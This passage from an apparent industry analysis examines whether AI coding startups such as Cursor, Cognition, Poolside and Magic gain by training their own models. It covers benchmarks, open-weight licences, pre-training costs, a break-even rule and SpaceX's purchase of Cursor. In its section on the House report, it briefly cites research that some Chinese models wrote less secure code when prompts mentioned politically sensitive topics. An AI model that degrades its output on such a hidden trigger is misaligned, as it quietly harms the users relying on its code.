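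But a company that writes a benchmark based on its idea of good code will probably train its models to write that kind of code, so the models will do well on the benchmark even if nobody cheats. Composer 2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on CursorBench but not on SWE-bench Multilingual. SWE-2 Flash scored almost four times as high as Meta's Muse Spark Open on the latest version of FrontierCode, but the two tied on another test, DeepSWE.

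Most of the scores on public benchmarks also come from the models' makers. The first Composer seemed to be available only inside Cursor, which made it harder for outsiders to test. The closest to an independent result for Composer 2.5 comes from Cognition, a competitor. Composer 2.5 scored 25.6% on FrontierCode in Cognition's July test, compared with 43.0% for GPT-5.5. The gap was smaller on Terminal-Bench, where they scored 76.0% and 84.2%. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* had described the two models as rivals, which may or may not match a developer's experience, depending on the kind of work.

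Composer 2.5 is now far behind the best models. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 54.6% on the same version of FrontierCode, more than twice Composer 2.5's score.

SWE-2.1 is much closer, trailing Opus 5.5 by six points on the newest FrontierCode. On the four outside tests in Cognition's announcement, it scores between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the best result listed. The table of scores doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so there is some doubt about how SWE-2.1 compares with the very top of the market.

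SWE-2 also fell further behind GPT-6 Astra on a harder test. In September, it was about three points behind on FrontierCode 1.1. On the harder version Cognition released in October, SWE-2 scored 23.9% and Astra 42.8%, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). A startup whose model scores nearly as well as a rented one should therefore check whether the test includes its customers' hardest work.

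### How much of the work they carry

A model saves money only on the requests it handles, and the companies disclose little about how many those are. Cognition reported that SWE-1.6 became the most used model in Windsurf, but with a dozen models on offer, the most used one could still handle well under half of the requests. Cursor can send users to Composer through Auto, its automatic model selection, but it doesn't give Composer's share of requests in its posts about the model.

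Promotions also make the models' popularity hard to interpret. SWE-2 Flash was free until the end of November, and Composer 2.5 came with a double usage allowance for its first week. Spending by customers who pay full price for every model would better show which ones they prefer.

### Licences and future base models

A startup that adapts an open-weight model still depends on the company that made the model. Moonshot's licence for the original Kimi K2 allowed commercial use, but required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Cursor had about $100 million in monthly revenue by the end of 2025, so a similar term in a later licence would apply to it.

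Licences are becoming stricter. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A startup that grows large using a model with such a licence could have to pay the model's maker, much as it would for API access.

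The base model also goes out of date. Cursor spent months training Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2.5, but by July 2026 Moonshot's newer Kimi K2.7 Code was ahead of it on two of the three benchmarks that Cognition ran. Kimi K3.1 also beats Cognition's SWE-2.1 on Terminal-Bench, though not on the other four coding tests in Cognition's announcement.

Losing access to new releases wouldn't stop a startup's progress immediately. Cognition built both SWE-2 and SWE-2.1 on Kimi K3, and raised its FrontierCode 2.0 score from 24.1 to 41.3 in the eleven weeks between them. A startup can also reuse its training system on a new base model, as Cognition did when it built models on Kimi K2.7, Kimi K3 and the American Inkling-Small within about four months. Cognition's practice tasks and training methods may therefore be worth more in the long run than any one set of weights.

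### The House report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their three examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The chairs compared the models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it.

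Bot Mutiny, which read about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, found no allegation there that the companies had broken the law. The chairs recommended barring Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. If Congress passed such a ban and it covered adapted models, Cursor couldn't sell Composer 2.5 for those uses, and Cognition couldn't sell SWE-2.1 for them. The chairs also want a standard for recording where a model comes from, which would make it harder to launch a product without naming its base model, as Cursor did with Composer 2.

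The report cites researchers who found that certain Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Further training might remove this behaviour, but a startup would have to test for it specifically, because ordinary coding tasks would rarely trigger it. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees acknowledged that sending data to China is less of a worry when a company runs the model on American servers.

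The report also cites an assessment by American security agencies that six leading Chinese developers had copied American models' abilities by training on those models' output on an industrial scale. In July, a senior White House official had accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's leading model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). If the accusation is true, a startup that obeys Anthropic's ban on training with Claude's output could still end up using a base model that another company trained on that output.

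*SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere told the committees it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of the geopolitical risk. Phasing them out would be easier for Cursor than for most startups, because it can use the Grok models it now helps SpaceX train.

### American alternatives

An independent startup that wants to avoid Chinese models can build on an American one, but those are weaker. The highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the House committees used, behind six Chinese models. Meta released a large open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, in October 2026. The scores below are Cognition's, and the sizes are in billions of weights.

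| Model | Country of base | Total size / used per token | FrontierCode 2.0 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | US | 276 / 12 | 3.2 | 17.4 | 0.9 |
| SWE-2 Flash | US | 276 / 12 | 24.0 | 60.1 | 20.0 |
| Muse Spark Open | US | 816 / 42 | 6.2 | 60.0 | 8.0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | China | 320 / 18 | 14.2 | 63.4 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 763 / 16 | 19.3 | 77.0 | 42.3 |

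Cognition made SWE-2 Flash by training Inkling-Small, a model from the American company Thinking Machines. The training improved the model greatly, and Cognition sells it at a fifth of the price of SWE-2. But on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, it still scores below both of the Chinese models, which had no training from Cognition. A startup that insists on an American base model therefore has to do much more training to match the models that Chinese developers give away.

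Meta's model does better than Inkling-Small on all three tests before any further training, so it might be a better starting point. But it uses three and a half times as many weights per token, which would make it more expensive to train and run.

Cognition called SWE-2 Flash "fully American" when it launched the model on November 4. On November 24, four days after the House report, it released SWE-2.1, which is based on Kimi K3 and scores 17 points higher on FrontierCode 2.0. If a customer refuses Chinese models but wants a stronger model than SWE-2 Flash, Cognition has to buy access to one from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

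## Training a model from scratch: what it costs and when it pays

A startup that can't find a base model its customers will accept can pre-train its own. It then doesn't depend on another company's licence terms or new releases, but it has to pay for pre-training, which Cursor and Cognition got for free.

### What pre-training needs

Training a model takes about 6*ND* calculations by a common rule of thumb, where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. A model that used 32 billion weights per token, as Kimi K2.5 does, and trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 2.9 × 10^24 calculations.

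Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports costs of about $0.5 million for a run with half the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and about $4 million for a run ten times as large. At those prices, the run in the example would cost $7 million to $9 million.

That covers only the chip time for one successful run. A developer also has to pay for testing its methods on smaller models and for failed runs. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that less than half of that went to the final training runs of its released models.

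Staff are expensive too. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, while energy accounted for only 2% to 6%. Poolside's team was small for the field. Its co-founder Eiso Kant told Latent Space that fewer than 70 people built its model, or fewer than 115 counting all the engineers and researchers who helped. At a hypothetical $1 million each per year, including shares, 115 people would cost $115 million annually.

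The data has to be good as well as plentiful. According to Contrary Research, Poolside's early models learned partly by attempting tasks in more than 500,000 open-source projects and getting feedback from running the code. More computing power helps less if a developer runs out of new text. Magic estimates that it would cost over $100 million to train a model as good as its larger one using the methods of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and says the estimate doesn't account for whether enough data exists.

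A company needs many chips at once to compete with the best models. In late 2025, Poolside tried to raise $2 billion to pay for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or about $50,000 per chip. Its founders later told investors that 10,000 to 20,000 of these chips would be enough to "rival the current frontier". At the same price, those chips would cost $500 million to $1 billion.

This is over a hundred times what Magic spent on its larger run. Part of the gap comes from Magic's more efficient methods. But Magic's figure covers only pre-training, while Poolside also needed chips for experiments, reinforcement learning, and probably more than one model.

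### Why the cost recurs

A trained model loses its commercial value as better ones appear. On July 21, 2026, Poolside listed scores on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, and the best was 73.0%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By late November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, had scored 77.0% in Cognition's comparison. Poolside and Cognition may have used different harnesses, so the four-point difference may not mean much. But anyone could now download a model that did about as well on this test as the best one on sale four months earlier.

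Suppose each model costs *K* to train and stays useful for *L* months, and the training staff cost *W* a year. The yearly cost is then 12*K*/*L* + *W*. A startup that spends $30 million on each model, replaces it every six months and pays its training staff $40 million a year would spend $100 million a year in total. If it had to retrain every three months to keep up with better models, it would spend $160 million.

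Some of the investment in one model carries over to the next, including the code, the practice tasks and the staff's experience. Poolside built an automated system for training models, the Model Factory, and used it to release three models in three months.

But staying near the frontier also gets more expensive with each generation of models. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. Poolside's founders expect a faster increase. They told investors that next year's leading models would need a cluster "far more than an order of magnitude" larger. Ten times their estimate for the current frontier would be 100,000 to 200,000 chips, or $5 billion to $10 billion at $50,000 each. They said the scarcity of data centre space and rentable chips was also an obstacle.

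### A break-even rule

Suppose a startup spends *A* a year on API fees, and its own model could replace a share *f* of that spending. Each dollar replaced saves *s* after the cost of running the model. If training and staff cost *F* a year, the model saves money when *f* × *s* × *A* is greater than *F*.

The table assumes that the startup's own model does the work behind 60% of its bill and saves 80 cents on each of those dollars, so the startup saves 48% of the whole bill before paying for training. It compares a post-training effort that costs $100 million a year with a pre-training effort that costs $1 billion. The $650 million row is one estimate of what Cursor was paying Anthropic in 2025.

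| Yearly API bill | Saving before training costs | Net result with post-training | Net result with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $24 million | −$76 million | −$976 million |
| $200 million | $96 million | −$4 million | −$904 million |
| $650 million | $312 million | +$212 million | −$688 million |
| $1 billion | $480 million | +$380 million | −$520 million |
| $2.5 billion | $1.2 billion | +$1.1 billion | +$200 million |

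Post-training a model breaks even when a startup's API bill reaches about $208 million a year, and pre-training one breaks even at about $2.1 billion. A startup the size of Replit, whose discounted contract with OpenAI is worth a little over $100 million a year, would lose money on either. It could still save money with a smaller programme, such as adapting a model for $20 million a year, which would break even at an annual API bill of $50 million.

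With an API bill of $2.5 billion, pre-training a model costs less than renting one but still saves much less than post-training. To make up the $900 million difference, the startup's own base model would have to save 84% of the API bill instead of 48%. It would have to handle nearly all of the work, including the hardest tasks, and cost very little to run.

The result depends heavily on *f* and *s*, and both are easy to overestimate. The share *f* is a share of the bill, not of requests. A startup's own model will usually take the easier requests first, and these use fewer tokens, so it could handle half of all requests but replace only a fifth of the bill.

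The saving *s* can also be smaller than the gap between listed prices. In the earlier 40-call example, the task cost 37% as much with Composer 2.5 as with Claude Opus 5.5, so *s* is about 0.63. That lowers the saving on a $1 billion bill from $480 million to $378 million.

Discounts reduce the benefit of training further. If a provider offers 30% off, the $1 billion bill falls to $700 million, and the startup's own model would then save another $300 million instead of $480 million. A startup that could credibly threaten to train a model might therefore gain a lot without training one, if the provider cuts its price in response.

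The rule also compares training a model with renting one, but the startup's real alternative may be to use an open-weight model without training it. According to a post on X relayed by Latent Space, AT&T sends 40% of its employees' AI use to open models, and its coding costs fell by 56% with a 2% drop in quality. AT&T uses coding tools rather than making them, and the figures are second-hand, but they suggest that a company can save a great deal by routing work to open models, without training its own.

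Suppose a startup could move 40% of its bill to an open-weight model as released, or 60% after post-training it, with the same saving of 80 cents on the dollar. Post-training then adds only 16% of the bill to the savings, which raises the bill needed to cover a $100 million programme from $208 million to $625 million, an amount very few coding startups spend.

### Adding customers and cut-offs to the rule

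A startup can also gain or lose customers by using its own model. The full rule adds the gross profit from customers who come for a better or faster model, subtracts the gross profit from those who leave because the model is worse, and adds the value of protection against losing a supplier.

With the same *f* and *s*, a startup with $375 million in revenue and a $250 million API bill would save $120 million and spend $100 million on post-training, for a gain of $20 million a year. Its gross profit before training costs would then be $245 million, so the gain would disappear if 8% of its customers left because they preferred the old model.

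A larger startup has more room for error. With $1.5 billion in revenue and a $1 billion bill, it gains $380 million a year and could lose almost two-fifths of its customers before renting would have been better. Customers are also less likely to leave if they can still choose a rented model for difficult work, so the startup has a good reason to keep offering one.

Protection against a cut-off is worth roughly the chance of one multiplied by the loss that owning a model would prevent. If the smaller startup had a 10% chance each year of a cut-off that would cost it $50 million in gross profit, full protection would be worth $5 million a year. It might reasonably pay more if a cut-off could bankrupt it. But a second supplier or an open-weight model used without further training would prevent some of the same loss, so the value of training includes only the additional loss it prevents. Owning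 a model also wouldn't prevent the whole loss. When OpenAI decided to withhold its newest models from Cursor, customers who specifically wanted GPT-6 Astra would not have accepted Composer instead.

### Poolside

Poolside raised $126 million in 2023 and $500 million in October 2024, and planned to use the money to expand to 10,000 Nvidia chips. By May 2025 it had two models, Malibu for complex tasks and Point for code completion, but the public couldn't use either. Its customers were large companies and government agencies that it didn't name, according to Contrary Research. In March 2025, its co-founder Jason Warner had said that most companies should build applications, not foundation models, unless they were committed to advancing intelligence as a core capability.

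Poolside then tried to grow quickly. In October 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to supply it with more than 40,000 GB300 chips and to become the main tenant of Project Horizon, a data centre campus Poolside was planning in West Texas (Converge Digest, *CoreWeave Partners with Poolside AI*, 2025). Poolside planned to raise $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. According to The American Bazaar, it already had more than $1 billion in commitments, including about $700 million from existing investors, and Nvidia was considering investing up to $1 billion.

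This wasn't enough. Poolside's founders wrote to investors in August 2026 that they had six weeks to raise the $2 billion, "didn't close it in time", and lost the cluster. Poolside needed the money before it knew whether the resulting model would sell, whereas a startup that rents its model can buy more tokens as its revenue grows.

Without the cluster, Poolside built smaller models and released their weights. Laguna S 2.1, from July 2026, has 118 billion weights and uses 8 billion of them for each token. The scores below are percentages from Poolside's launch announcement, and the sizes are in billions of weights.

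| Model | Total size / used per token | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna S 2.1 | 118 / 8 | 70.2 | 59.4 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max | 1,600 / 49 | 64.0 | 55.4 | 9.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 / 50 | 88.3 | Not listed | 69.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Undisclosed | 88.0 | 80.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Undisclosed | 88.8 | Not listed | 73.0 |

Laguna did very well for its size. On all three tests, it beat a DeepSeek model with more than 13 times as many weights, but it was far behind the best models. Poolside points out that the top scores on older tests tend to bunch together, which makes models look more alike than they are. Laguna's gap to the best models was widest on DeepSWE, which is harder. A startup choosing a model for difficult work in July would have done better with Kimi K3, which it could also download.

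A month later, Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license the Model Factory and to offer jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* that Nvidia is also investing $1 billion in the rest of the company, at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money. The licence is not exclusive. The founders are staying, and they insisted in their letter that the deal was "not an acquisition" and "not an acquihire". But 109 people is close to the whole group of engineers and researchers that Kant had described shortly before.

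The deal was excellent for Poolside's investors, who will receive the $6 billion by the end of 2027. If they had put in little more than the $626 million from the two earlier rounds, they will get back almost ten times their money. The deal is less encouraging for startups that hope to support themselves by selling coding products built on their own models, because Nvidia paid for the system that makes the models and for access to the people who run it. Poolside hasn't published revenue figures that would show whether its products could have covered training costs.

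After more than three years of training models for software engineering, Poolside's founders came to expect that kind of work to earn low margins. In their letter, they said they expected open-source models to "fully" commoditize human-level intelligence, and thought scientific discovery would create more lasting value. They have not said what the company will do next.

### Private deployment for banks and defence

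Some banks, defence agencies and other customers won't let their code leave their own systems, which gave Poolside a reason to own its model that the break-even rule doesn't include. Poolside can install its models on a customer's servers or in the customer's private section of a cloud, as Sacra describes, and send engineers to set them up. A startup that uses Claude or GPT through an API can't put the model on a customer's disconnected network.

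Demand for models that run on a customer's own servers is limited, because many companies with strict rules are satisfied with a private cloud, where Amazon and Microsoft already sell leading models. To serve the rest, a startup needs a model's weights, but it doesn't need to have trained the model from scratch. It could install an adapted version of Kimi or Inkling on the customer's servers.

Training from scratch helps only if the customer also cares where the model came from. Poolside says it excluded code under certain restrictive open-source licences from its training data, which a startup can't verify for a base model it downloaded. A defence agency may also refuse a Chinese model, and Poolside had a lead among the open-weight alternatives for a while. In the results Poolside listed in July, its Laguna S 2.1 beat the open-weight models from two American companies, Nvidia and Thinking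 Machines, on Terminal-Bench. That lead ended in October with Meta's Muse Spark Open, which scored 60.0% on DeepSWE, against Laguna's 40.4% in Poolside's own test. Meta's model needs much more powerful hardware, so Laguna may still suit a customer with few chips.

Because Poolside published Laguna's weights, competitors can also install the model for the same customers. Poolside's advantage therefore has to come from support and from adapting the model to each customer's code, but Contrary Research reported that customers had found Poolside's support team too small.

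Training a model from scratch pays for a startup in this market if the gross profit from customers it couldn't otherwise serve exceeds the cost of training. At a gross margin of 70%, the startup would need about $143 million a year in revenue from those customers to cover a $100 million training programme. Government contracts could be large enough, but a startup should have good evidence that these customers would reject an adapted model before paying to pre-train its own.

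### Magic

Magic had raised $465 million by August 2024, when it announced LTM-2-mini, a model with a context window of 100 million tokens. Its first model, LTM-1, had handled 5 million the year before. The Decoder reported that Magic was also building supercomputers with Google Cloud and Nvidia.

A model normally has to store information about every token in its context. Magic calculated in *100M Token Context Windows* that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, would need the memory of 638 Nvidia H100 chips to store this information for one user with a 100-million-token context. LTM-2-mini needed a small fraction of one H100's memory. Magic tested the model by hiding chains of random characters in the context and asking it to follow them, and accuracy was mostly between 85% and 100%.

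A coding agent with that much memory could hold a whole large project at once without summarising earlier work. But following random characters is much simpler than writing software, and Magic never turned LTM-2-mini into a coding product for sale. According to the directory SuperFreshAI, Magic's website still had no product to install and no price list in June 2026. So Magic has had no visible revenue from coding customers in about four years.

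In September 2026, Magic reported that its $0.5 million pre-training run had matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about a fiftieth of the computing. Magic compared the models by how well they predicted private code, research papers and mathematical reasoning that they had not trained on. Its $4 million run beat the best open base model on all three, with prediction errors 4% to 5% lower.

This would be a large saving, and better prediction tends to help in later training, as Cursor found in its small experiments. But Magic hasn't yet shown what its new model can do as a coding agent, and says it still needs to combine efficient pre-training with reinforcement learning and long context.

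If Magic's method works as well at larger sizes, chips for pre-training would no longer be the main expense for a startup like this, and the API bill at which training breaks even would fall a long way. With $10 million a year for runs and $70 million for staff, it would be about $167 million under the earlier assumptions. The startup would still have to pay for experiments and post-training, and people who know the method would be hard to hire. Other developers may find similar savings. If the makers of open-weight models do, they will give away stronger base models, and a startup will again have less reason to train its own.

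The $4 million covers only the final run, and Magic, which had raised $465 million two years earlier, already had the method. Most startups would first have to pay to find one.

### Cursor's agreement with SpaceX

Cursor had far more money and customers than Poolside or Magic. Its backers had invested more than $3 billion by June 2026. But when it partnered with SpaceX in April, it said a shortage of computing power was holding back its training.

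SpaceX had plenty of chips, and in February it had acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. But *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok model lagged its main rivals, especially at writing code. Under its April agreement with Cursor, SpaceX would either buy the company for $60 billion later in the year or pay it $10 billion for their work together.

Granda (2026), in *SpaceX x Cursor*, an analysis for PitchBook, expected SpaceX to buy Cursor if Cursor used SpaceX's chips to build a coding model as good as the best. If Cursor failed, SpaceX would not buy it, and the $10 billion would be "the largest breakup fee in history". Either outcome would give Cursor several times the $2 billion it had been trying to raise.

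Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May. SpaceX reportedly gave it access to tens of thousands of chips for the model (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B*). Cursor also used a training method called Muon, which let it do some of the work on eight chips instead of 16. On June 16, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor with SpaceX shares.

In July, the two companies released Grok 4.5, their first joint Grok model. It scored 54.0% on DeepSWE in Poolside's list, level with Claude Sonnet 5 but well below Claude Fable 5 at 70.0% and the open-weight Kimi K3 at 69.0%. A large supply of chips had not yet produced a leading model, although a few months is a short time to see the full effect.

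Grok 4.6 came out on August 12, two days before the purchase closed. Cursor called the model "an early look at what we can now build together". Cursor also said that access to SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that were cheaper to run. That is plausible, since a company with more chips can train a small model for longer, but the announcement included no cost figures or test results to support it.

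### Two readings of the sale

One reading of the sale is that SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor because Cursor owned a model. Granda thought SpaceX was paying for the model, Cursor's user data and its large customer base. Cursor's ability to train a model was clearly part of the attraction, and the April announcement was about building one together.

But Composer can account for only part of the price. Investors had been ready to value Cursor at $50 billion before SpaceX's offer, when it still sold a lot of access to Claude and GPT. SpaceX already had its own models and the chips to train more, but it lacked a popular coding product, the data from more than a million daily users and people who knew how to use that data. It also signed the binding agreement before Grok 4.5 came out, so it didn't wait for proof that the joint work could produce a top model.

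The other reading, which fits Cursor's explanation much better, is that even a leading startup couldn't afford to train a competitive model alone. The $2 billion Cursor was trying to raise would have paid for about 40,000 chips at the price Poolside faced, and Poolside's founders expected next year's best models to need far more. According to Granda, SpaceX had computing power equivalent to a million H100 chips.

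Cursor could afford to make Composer, which handled useful work at a low price, but it couldn't afford to make a model that competed with the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. It sold because it wanted to build something more ambitious than its customers' fees and a $2 billion round could pay for, not because it was running out of money. It had investors for another round, and its gross margin was improving.

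Cognition's experience suggests that Cursor might have stayed independent if it had kept to adapting open-weight models. In September, Parekh noted that Cognition had raised more than $2 billion at a valuation of $48 billion, nearly twice its valuation in May (*‘Coming from Behind’. Cognition, ElevenLabs & Amazon AWS. ARD #158*, 2026). The valuation shows that investors will support this strategy on a very large scale, though it doesn't prove that the strategy is profitable.

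The sale also made Cursor dependent on SpaceX. Cursor no longer has to raise billions for chips, but SpaceX now decides how many it gets and what it trains on them. SpaceX had recently agreed to provide data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so Deutscher found it unclear how much would be left for Cursor's team. Granda warned that Cursor's users valued being able to choose any company's model, and that SpaceX might push them towards Grok.
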